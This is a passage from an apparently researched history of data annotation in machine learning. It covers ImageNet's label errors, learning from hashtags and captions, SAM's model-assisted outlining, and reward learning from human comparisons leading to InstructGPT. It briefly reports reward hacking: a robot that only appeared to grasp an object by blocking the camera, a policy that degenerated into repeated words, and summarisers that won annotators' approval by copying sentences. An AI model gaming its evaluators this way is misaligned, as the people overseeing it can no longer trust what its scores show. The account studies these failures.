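| 3 | 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 85% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 49% |
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 23% |
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 12% |

Two "yes" votes with no dissent made it nearly certain that an image showed a cat, but when the question was whether it showed a Burmese cat, they left a 17% chance that it didn't. Three "yes" votes for "Burmese cat" gave only slightly more confidence than one did for "cat".

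The table also gives weak evidence that the workers' errors were not independent. If they had been, each extra "yes" would have multiplied the odds by the same amount. For "Burmese cat", the second "yes" multiplied them by about 2.2 and the third by about 1.8. The difference is small and comes from a limited sample, but it is what we would expect if many workers mistook the same cats for Burmese.

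Deng and colleagues had no breeder to check each picture, so the answer counted as correct in the first sample was presumably the one that most of its ten or more voters chose. If so, 97% is the chance that a larger group of similar workers would also have answered "yes".

### Checking ImageNet's labels

Outside researchers later tested the labels. Most worked on the 2012 competition's validation set, 50,000 photographs with public labels that researchers still use to compare models.

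For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. But when the researchers chose only photographs that nearly every crowd worker had accepted, average scores were about 2 points higher than on the original. So the level of agreement required to include a photograph affects how accurate a model appears to be, even if every label is right.

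In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had models propose labels for the validation photographs and asked people which ones applied. The best models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to find suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. The figure is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

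The most thorough audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled all 50,000 photographs. The team trained seven annotators instead of asking a crowd to confirm a name. The annotators received related categories together and studied the photographs in each category before writing its definition. They then drew a box around every object that stood out and belonged to one of the 1,000 categories.

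They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This figure combines three situations:

- 2,763 photographs showed one of the 1,000 categories, but not the one on the label.
- 1,387 showed several of the categories, none of them the one on the label.
- 1,886, or 3.8% of the total, showed none of the categories at all.

33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk might show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet categories. If the original label is "computer mouse", it is correct, but the answer "keyboard" counts as an error. Earlier audits had put the share of photographs with several valid labels between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is higher because they began by labelling every object they could find, so it partly depends on how thoroughly the annotators looked.

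These new labels are not definitive either. None of the annotators specialised in fine distinctions between animals, and they could see models' suggestions, which may have influenced them. On one set of difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. The researchers also preferred to redefine a category to suit its photographs rather than reject them, so the error rate would probably have been higher under WordNet's original definitions.

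GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, scored 72.5% with the old labels and 77.6% with the new ones. EVA-02, a vision model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, although the new scoring accepted any valid label and should have helped every model. EVA-02 matched the old labels on about 43,940 photographs, and the published results imply that the old label was right for at most 42,570 of these. It therefore repeated the original mistake on at least 1,370, or about a third, of the 4,150 photographs that had a wrong label when a right one was available. Some of those objects look like the wrong category, but the model probably also learned some of the crowd's mistakes from the training photographs, which raised its score on a test containing the same mistakes.

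### From 99.7% to 88%

In 2009 Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of ImageNet's labels were correct. This figure and the one from 2026 can both be accurate, because they cover different photographs and measure different things.

The 2009 check covered 80 categories sampled from the mammal and vehicle branches of an early version of ImageNet. The 2026 audit covered all 1,000 competition categories, including tools, clothes, furniture and snakes, but only in the validation set, so the 12% can't simply be applied to the training photographs.

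In 2009 an independent group of people checked whether each photograph belonged in its category. A photograph of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard passes that check as a picture of a mouse, so the 33.3% of photographs with several valid labels don't contradict the earlier result. The 12% is harder to reconcile with it. Volkov and colleagues point out that the original workers saw a picture with a proposed name, while their own annotators had to look at the pictures first and work out what the category contained.

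The annotators in 2026 traced one photograph in the category "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed its label to "sidewinder". The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, so a worker who has just read the definition of the viper will probably answer "yes" to the photograph, and a second group of non-experts will probably do the same. Categories could drift in the same way, a few plausible pictures at a time. The category "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

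So the 99.7% largely measures how often a second group of people agreed with the first. This helps catch carelessness, a real danger with tens of thousands of anonymous workers, but is much less useful for catching mistakes that both groups would make.

Recht and colleagues reproduced the procedure's faults when they copied it to build their test set of 10,000 photographs. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of those photographs have wrong labels.

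### Categories for people

The viper had a correct label, but ImageNet also took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, and for many of these even careful annotators could not have produced a good label. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) found photographs of ordinary people labelled with insults and moral judgements, including a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic".

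Nobody can tell from a photo whether a person is a failure. But workers who share a stereotype may agree on which photos fit it, and both majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model would treat that agreement as evidence that the label is correct. Workers may understand the word perfectly, so quizzing them on its definition doesn't fix the mistake of asking them to judge this from a photo.

ImageNet's maintainers largely accepted this. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people offensive or sensitive and began removing them. They then asked crowd workers how easily each of the other 1,239 brought a picture to mind, since a category such as "philanthropist" may be harmless and still have no particular appearance. Only 158 of these were rated easy enough to picture.

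Most vision models of the 2010s never trained on these categories, because the competition's 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers.

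## How computer vision came to need fewer paid labels

Despite these faults, networks trained on ImageNet came to dominate computer vision after 2012, and many researchers credited its labels for their success. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, wrote of "unanimous agreement" that the field's progress came from large labelled datasets and powerful computers. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, argued that human annotations "remain indispensable". They worked at Scale AI, a data vendor with an interest in that conclusion, although their review also covers evidence against it.

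Experiments after 2012 weakened each of the three premises behind the claim that paid crowds were necessary: deep networks needed about a million labelled images, those labels had to be clean, and only paid crowds could supply them. All three were reasonable in 2012.

### Fewer images, but not fewer labels

Large networks need a lot of data, but not necessarily a million images. Emam and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by He and others, who trained object detectors on COCO. Some detectors started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. With enough training, both groups performed about equally well. Pretraining gave a clear advantage only when the researchers used less than a tenth of COCO.

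COCO's training set has only about 118,000 photographs. But at the dataset's average of 7.7 labelled objects per photograph, it has roughly 900,000 labels, each more expensive than an ImageNet label. The experiment shows that ImageNet wasn't essential for this task, but annotators still had to label COCO.

### Training on wrong labels

Sun and colleagues used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images, to test whether labels had to be accurate. An algorithm had assigned the images 375 million labels using text on web pages, links between pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. Some pictures labelled "tortoise", for example, showed tortoiseshell glasses.

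A network trained only on ImageNet correctly labelled 77.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs on its first guess, a stricter measure than that of the 2012 contest, which allowed five guesses. The same kind of network scored 79.2% when it trained on JFT-300M first and ImageNet second. The gain is small for 250 times as many images, but it shows that a very large collection can be useful even if a fifth of its labels are wrong. JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of the 50,000 validation photographs, but removing those photographs from the test barely changed the scores.

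Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, got a larger gain from Instagram hashtags. Hashtags are poor labels, partly because, as *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out, some of them, such as "#repost", don't describe the picture as "#cat" does, and people leave out most of what a photograph shows. Mahajan and colleagues did little to clean them up beyond merging synonyms such as "#brownbear" and "#ursusarctos". They trained networks on up to 3.5 billion images, but their best ImageNet result came from 940 million images with hashtags that matched ImageNet's categories. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, this network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for training on ImageNet alone.

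The researchers also deliberately replaced some hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Random errors do little damage because they push the model's weights in different directions and largely cancel out over a billion images. The experiment did not test shared errors, such as most people confusing the same two snakes, which don't cancel out.

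Hashtags also don't indicate where an object is in an image. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to find points on the human body, such as joints, those pretrained on hashtags scored lower than those pretrained on ImageNet (65.3 against 67.0).

### Learning from captions

The researchers did not pay for the hashtags, which people had typed for their own reasons. Even fast crowd work was expensive at such a scale. Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, made yes-or-no labelling ten times faster by showing each image for a tenth of a second and correcting for workers' delayed key presses. Five workers needed half a second in total per image, compared with 5.1 seconds for three workers at normal speed. The accepted labels were equally precise, although the method can miss more of the objects. Even at half a second per image, asking one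 question about each of 400 million images would take about 55,000 hours of work.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's CLIP model on 400 million images and the text that already accompanied them online. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length.

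Suppose a training batch contains photographs of a dog, a bridge and a cake, each with its caption. Of the nine possible pairs of photograph and caption, three are real. Training makes the list of numbers representing the photograph and the list representing the caption more alike for the real pairs and less alike for the other six. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, so many captions in a batch probably mentioned dogs, and matching them correctly required finer distinctions than telling a dog from a bridge.

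To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list of numbers with the list for each category name and chooses the closest match. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples. ResNet-50, a widely used older network, had reached the same accuracy by training on all of them. A similar attempt in 2017 had scored 11.5%.

Captions were less efficient than labels, since CLIP needed about 300 times as many images to match an older network. The best model at the time scored 88.4% on ImageNet. The researchers collected CLIP's training images by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including the synsets (sets of synonyms) from WordNet, the database that ImageNet's categories came from.

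### Learning without labels or captions

Self-supervised learning creates a training task from the images themselves. In Meta's DINO series, a program cuts several pieces from one photograph and feeds them to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one piece matches the teacher's output for another. A dog's head and its back legs should therefore produce similar outputs, even though no one has labelled either as part of a dog. The simplest way for the two networks to match would be to produce the same output for every photograph, so training also encourages outputs to spread out.

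The original DINO reached 80.1% on ImageNet, according to the survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues reported 88.4% for a much larger successor. They also listed 89.3% for Perception Encoder, which learned from captions, and 89.5% for ViT-22B, which learned from labels on billions of Google's images and was tested slightly differently.

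| Model | What it mainly learned from | Use of ImageNet's training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | Whole network | 76.2% |
| Mahajan and colleagues' comparison network | ImageNet labels | Whole network | 79.8% |
| Mahajan and colleagues' best network | Hashtags | Fine-tuning | 85.4% |
| CLIP | Captions | None | 76.2% |
| DINO | Images alone | Last layer | 80.1% |
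| DINOv3 | Images alone | Last layer | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | Last layer | 89.3% |
| ViT-22B | Labels on Google's images | Last layer | 89.5% |

The differences among the last three models are too small to mean much, because the 2026 re-annotation found that about 12% of the test's labels were wrong. On the new labels Beyer and colleagues collected in 2020, the three models scored 90.4%, 90.4% and 90.9%.

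The DINO scores still depend on ImageNet's labels, because a network trained only on images cannot name what they show. The researchers kept the network fixed and used the labels to train one final layer, which assigns the network's output to one of the 1,000 categories. In DINOv3, that layer has about 4 million weights, compared with 6.7 billion in the rest of the network.

DINOv3 also used earlier paid work indirectly. A tenth of its training used ImageNet photographs without their labels, but crowd workers had originally approved those photographs as examples of their categories. Most of the rest came from a pool of 17 billion Instagram images, which programs sorted and sampled for variety. In a shorter test run, a model trained on the final mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on unsorted images.

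### From 10 million outlines to a billion

People post captions online but rarely outlines of objects, so this kind of label was harder to replace. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, had a model help to make its own training data. They first trained the model, SAM, on existing public datasets, then gradually reduced the annotators' part:

1. Professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM proposed an outline, and they refined it if necessary. They made 4.3 million outlines on 120,000 images. The researchers retrained SAM six times along the way, and the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14.
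2. SAM outlined the objects it was confident about, and annotators added the ones it had missed. This produced another 5.9 million outlines on 180,000 images. The average time rose to 34 seconds again because these objects were harder.
3. SAM worked without annotators. It proposed outlines at 1,024 points on each image, and a program kept the most reliable ones and removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million images.

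A version of SAM trained only on the automatic outlines scored about half a point lower, on a 100-point scale, than one trained on all the outlines. To check quality, the researchers asked professional annotators to improve about 50,000 automatic outlines. In 94% of cases, the old and new outlines overlapped on more than 90% of their combined area. Earlier studies had found an overlap of 85–91% between outlines drawn separately by two people, but SAM's annotators started from the model's outline and may have left small errors alone.

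The SAM project probably didn't use less paid work than COCO. If annotators made all 10.2 million outlines in the first two stages, the reported times imply between 72,000 and 96,000 hours, compared with about 85,000 for COCO. But SAM's creators ended up with more than 400 times as many outlines. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) estimates that annotating one of these images with SAM's help would take over 30 minutes. At that rate, all 11 million images would have taken at least 5.5 million hours.

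### What people still did for SAM 3

SAM outlined objects without naming them. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) trained a successor, *SAM 3*, to outline every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". This brought back the problem of deciding what a label means.

One model suggested phrases for an image, and another proposed outlines for the objects matching each phrase. Annotators checked whether the outlines were good and whether any matching objects had been missed, much as crowd workers had checked ImageNet's boxes. They corrected the failures by hand. The first phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs.

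The researchers then used the annotators' decisions to train AI verifiers, which were versions of the language model Llama 3.2 that could do both checks. Chatbot developers also used models in place of human raters. The next two phases used the verifiers and added 122 million and 19.5 million pairs, while people concentrated on corrections. When the project moved to new kinds of image, people also had to provide some examples to improve the check for missing objects.

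In a test on food and drink, the average human time per pair of picture and phrase fell from 90 seconds for fully manual work to 23 seconds. Most of the saving came from phrases that matched nothing in the picture, which took 6 seconds instead of 71. When there was something to outline, the time fell only from 236 seconds to 152. For video, people took 40% longer when they started from the model's proposals than when they worked from scratch, but they found 9% more objects.

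A model trained on existing datasets and automatic labels scored 32.8 out of 100, and adding the partly human-checked data raised this to 47.4. But when Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of the training data and later added it back, automatic labels eventually worked about as well as human-corrected ones, as long as they were mixed with the high-quality data already collected for other subjects. SAM 3 still did poorly on specialist categories such as aircraft types and medical terms, though fine-tuning on a small number of human labels helped.

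### Showing that a method works, and continuing to use it

Researchers may need many labels to show that a method works, but fewer to keep using it. AlexNet's success depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs, but later networks learned from hashtags, captions or images alone. SAM needed about 10 million outlines made with people's help before it could produce a billion by itself. In both cases, the early paid work reduced the need for later paid work, except in specialist areas.

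It is less clear whether the first demonstration needed paid labels. Radford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Joulin and others, who trained AlexNet to predict which words appeared in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs. The network was about as useful for other tasks as one pretrained on ImageNet, so text people had written for free could probably have trained a network of this kind.

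Joulin and others drew on about 100 million Flickr photographs, some 80 times as many as AlexNet used in 2012. AlexNet's training took five to six days, so the same number of passes through the Flickr photographs would have taken more than a year on the same two processors. Few researchers would have risked that much computing time on an unproven method. Paid labels therefore probably made AlexNet's breakthrough come sooner, but they weren't the only way to reach it.

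### Labelled test sets

Researchers still relied on labelled test sets after they found other ways to train models. Krishna and colleagues explain that inconsistent labels may be tolerable in training but are much more damaging in evaluation. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 existing datasets, and Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on datasets including ImageNet and COCO.

On COCO, SAM's outlines scored 46.5, compared with 51.0 for a detector trained on COCO's own labels. But when Mintun and colleagues asked annotators to rate outlines from the two models on another dataset, SAM's got higher ratings. The researchers suspected that the detector had learned the habits of the people who made its training outlines, which helped it on tests whose outlines reflected the same habits.

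Three annotators labelled each image-phrase pair in SAM 3's main test set, because a phrase such as "large circular shape" can reasonably mean different things. The researchers scored the model's output against whichever of the three annotators' answers was closest to it. The model scored 54.1, and the researchers estimated human performance at 72.8.

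## How comparisons between outputs become a reward

In SAM 3's test set, a phrase such as "large circular shape" could have more than one reasonable answer, and writing tasks usually do. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, including one by a 20-year-old about to go on a first date at the beach. The poster's own summary mentioned being terrified, while a model's summary mentioned cycling there and wanting tips. Both are reasonable, and a hundred other people would probably each write a different one, so a majority vote cannot produce a label.

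Researchers could instead score a model's summary by counting how many words it shares with a human-written one, which is roughly how ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, works. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the better of two summaries by a model trained without human feedback, it matched annotators' choices about 57% of the time. For summaries by a model trained on human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

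### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

An annotator can write a demonstration for the model to imitate, rate a summary by giving it a score, or compare several summaries by picking the best.

Training a model to imitate human demonstrations makes the human text more probable, word by word. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that the model learns from bad demonstrations as readily as from good ones.

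Ratings let annotators mark down an invented fact, but they are hard to keep consistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked annotators for scores from 1 to 10. Two good annotators often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before combining them. When many scores were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Annotators also shifted their standards as the model's writing changed during training.

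An annotator's generosity doesn't affect a comparison, because it applies to both summaries. But one comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether both summaries are terrible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested whether this lost information matters by replacing annotators with a program that had access to the true reward. On simulated robot tasks, learning from the program's choices worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

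Judging a behaviour can also be easier than demonstrating it. Few people could work the joints of a simulated robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can see whether it has done one. This advantage disappears if the judge can't see what matters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

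### From a choice to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and a comparison is only a choice. To get from one to the other, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that people choose the higher-scoring output more reliably as the gap widens. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of outputs A and B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

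P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a reward of 1.2 and summary B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will choose A. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

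If the annotator chooses A: −ln 0.731 = 0.31

If the annotator chooses B: −ln 0.269 = 1.31

Training pushes the two rewards slightly further apart if the annotator chooses A, and pushes them together 2.7 times as strongly if the annotator chooses B, because the reward model had given B a lower probability of being chosen.

Many comparisons together help show how much better A is. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two reward scores is 1, and if 95 prefer A, when the gap is about 3. But most pairs get only one annotator, so the reward model has to learn the size of the gap from choices between similar outputs.

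Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same choice as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the rewards so that the Reddit posters' own summaries averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but an annotator can press the wrong key at any time. If that happened when the gap was 10, the loss would be 10, as much as from dozens of ordinary choices. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the loss from any single choice below about 3.

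For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number instead of predicting the next word. It already models language well, and it can score outputs that no annotator has read, which makes the method affordable. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human choices for a task, but the reward model scored all 2 million outputs that their models produced during training.

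### The penalty for drifting

The next step is to train the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to earn high rewards. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, p_new is the probability that the policy produces that output, and p_start is the probability that the starting model would produce it. The researchers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

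If the starting model would have written a summary once in a million attempts and the policy now writes it once in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main results, which makes the penalty 0.35. If the policy always writes a string of nonsense that the starting model would have produced once in 10³⁰ attempts, the penalty is about 3.5.

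Even with the penalty, training can change the model a lot. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, only about 52% of annotators would prefer A. But with β at 0.05, the ideal policy would write A about seven times as often as B. Real training stops short of the ideal, but it can still make the model write one output much more often than another when annotators only slightly prefer it.

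Without the penalty, the policy can stop producing ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without it, using a reward from a program that scored how much a text resembled a positive product review. The policy continued several quite different passages of fiction with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its outputs scored 99.97% positive on average.

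Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with a reward model based on people's choices. As they weakened the penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the summary of a post about taking up gymnastics was "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and its scores became useless far outside that range.

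The penalty can also preserve qualities that annotators were not asked to judge. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to choose the happiest continuation of a story and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, and on seven Atari games. These tasks already had a true reward, such as the game score. The researchers hid it from the program during training, even blacking out the score on the Atari screen, and used it afterwards to measure the results.

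Annotators watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better one, called it a tie or answered "can't tell". For the robots, they read a short description of what counted as good movement. For the Atari games, they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", such as the player's ship shooting an enemy ship.

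The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards while annotators compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was trained on their choices. To select the clips, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent annotators the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They wanted to avoid paying for answers that the models could already predict, but on some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

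Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500. Annotators took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that people had to review around 0.1% of the program's behaviour.

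On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human choices were usually slightly less useful than those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. But people did better than the program on Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

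The Atari results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices beat a standard method that used the true reward, because an untrained policy rarely passes another car by chance and annotators gave credit for getting closer. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even training on the error-free program's choices never matched training on the true reward.

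The evidence from real annotators is fairly limited, because each human result comes from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them only at the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

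Unlike the earlier tests, the backflip had no existing reward. The researchers, rather than hired annotators, made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the one-legged robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat. For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. According to OpenAI, this formula also produced a backflip, but it was "a lot less elegant".

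Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues, who published work on learning from people's preferences in 2012 and 2014. This earlier work dealt with much simpler tasks, relied on features designed by hand, and asked people to compare entire runs. Using short clips instead let Christiano and colleagues collect about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

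### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to text with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Annotators hired through the data vendor Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, so they had to read the source text only once for all four.

The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the new model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Increasing the number to 20,000 made almost no difference.

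Training the model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles took 60,000 comparisons for each kind of text. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, although it usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "okay". Annotators slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

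The instructions partly explain this. Annotators were supposed to penalise false information, but the instructions did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The second model's mistakes included swapping people's names.

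But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators also preferred copied text to human summaries that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to speed, since an annotator who wants to finish quickly can look for copied sentences and choose the summary that contains them. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and Gillick and Liu's crowd workers had also given the top rank to a program that copied opening sentences.

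Agreement was also low. The researchers picked the same summary or continuation as each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices among four, but they agreed with annotators only about 40% of the time. The problem was partly that the researchers wanted choices back within about 30 minutes, so that the reward model could keep up with the policy. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's choices had already been used in training.

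In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what annotators liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text remained fluent. Annotators had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving every annotator a way to stop the training.

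### Closer supervision of annotators

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, set out to fix the mismatch between what annotators chose and what researchers wanted. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check quality. Their paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports about 80 annotators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

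New annotators went through paid training. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. This revealed summaries that made sense only to someone who already knew what the post said.

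On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices between two summaries would agree 50% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators weren't necessarily better judges than the researchers. Across the whole training set, annotators' estimated agreement with researchers was lower, at 73%. The remaining disagreement was probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to careless work. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

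Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for only one choice per pair, to cover more pairs. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of their two main reward models preferred the original version 97% of the time, so it had learned to do more than recognise fluent writing. Doubling the number of comparisons improved a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8.

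Annotators preferred the best model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own about 70% of the time. Its summaries were longer, and adjusting for length reduced the figure to 65%. Annotators preferred a smaller model trained on comparisons to the posters 61% of the time, but preferred a model ten times its size that only imitated the posters' summaries just 43% of the time. The best model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although none of its comparisons involved news. OpenAI later used the same combination of comparisons, reward model and drift penalty for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

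Annotators gave the best model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the summaries by Reddit posters. The posters had written theirs quickly for other Reddit users, so these scores don't show that the model could beat a skilled writer. OpenAI says its models had probably not reached human level.

The comparisons were also expensive, taking thousands of hours of annotators' time. Even a total of 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, while comparing clips of a robot took a few seconds. The researchers did not test whether annotators' time would have been as well spent writing demonstrations, because collecting enough good ones for a fair test would have cost too much. The imitation models had learned from what Reddit users wrote, so careful paid demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

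## What annotators contributed to the first RLHF-trained assistants

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method behind OpenAI's summarising models to almost anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3, a language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. Only about 4% of the customers' requests were for summaries, while nearly half were for new text, such as a story or an advertisement.

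### Forty contractors and three datasets

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Because some requests touched on sensitive subjects, they screened candidates first. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also graded the candidate's own answers to sensitive requests and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final choice was partly subjective.

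The contractors first had to write prompts, the requests that a model answers, because GPT-3 users at the time seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Someone who wanted baby names might type a heading and "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and let the model continue the list.

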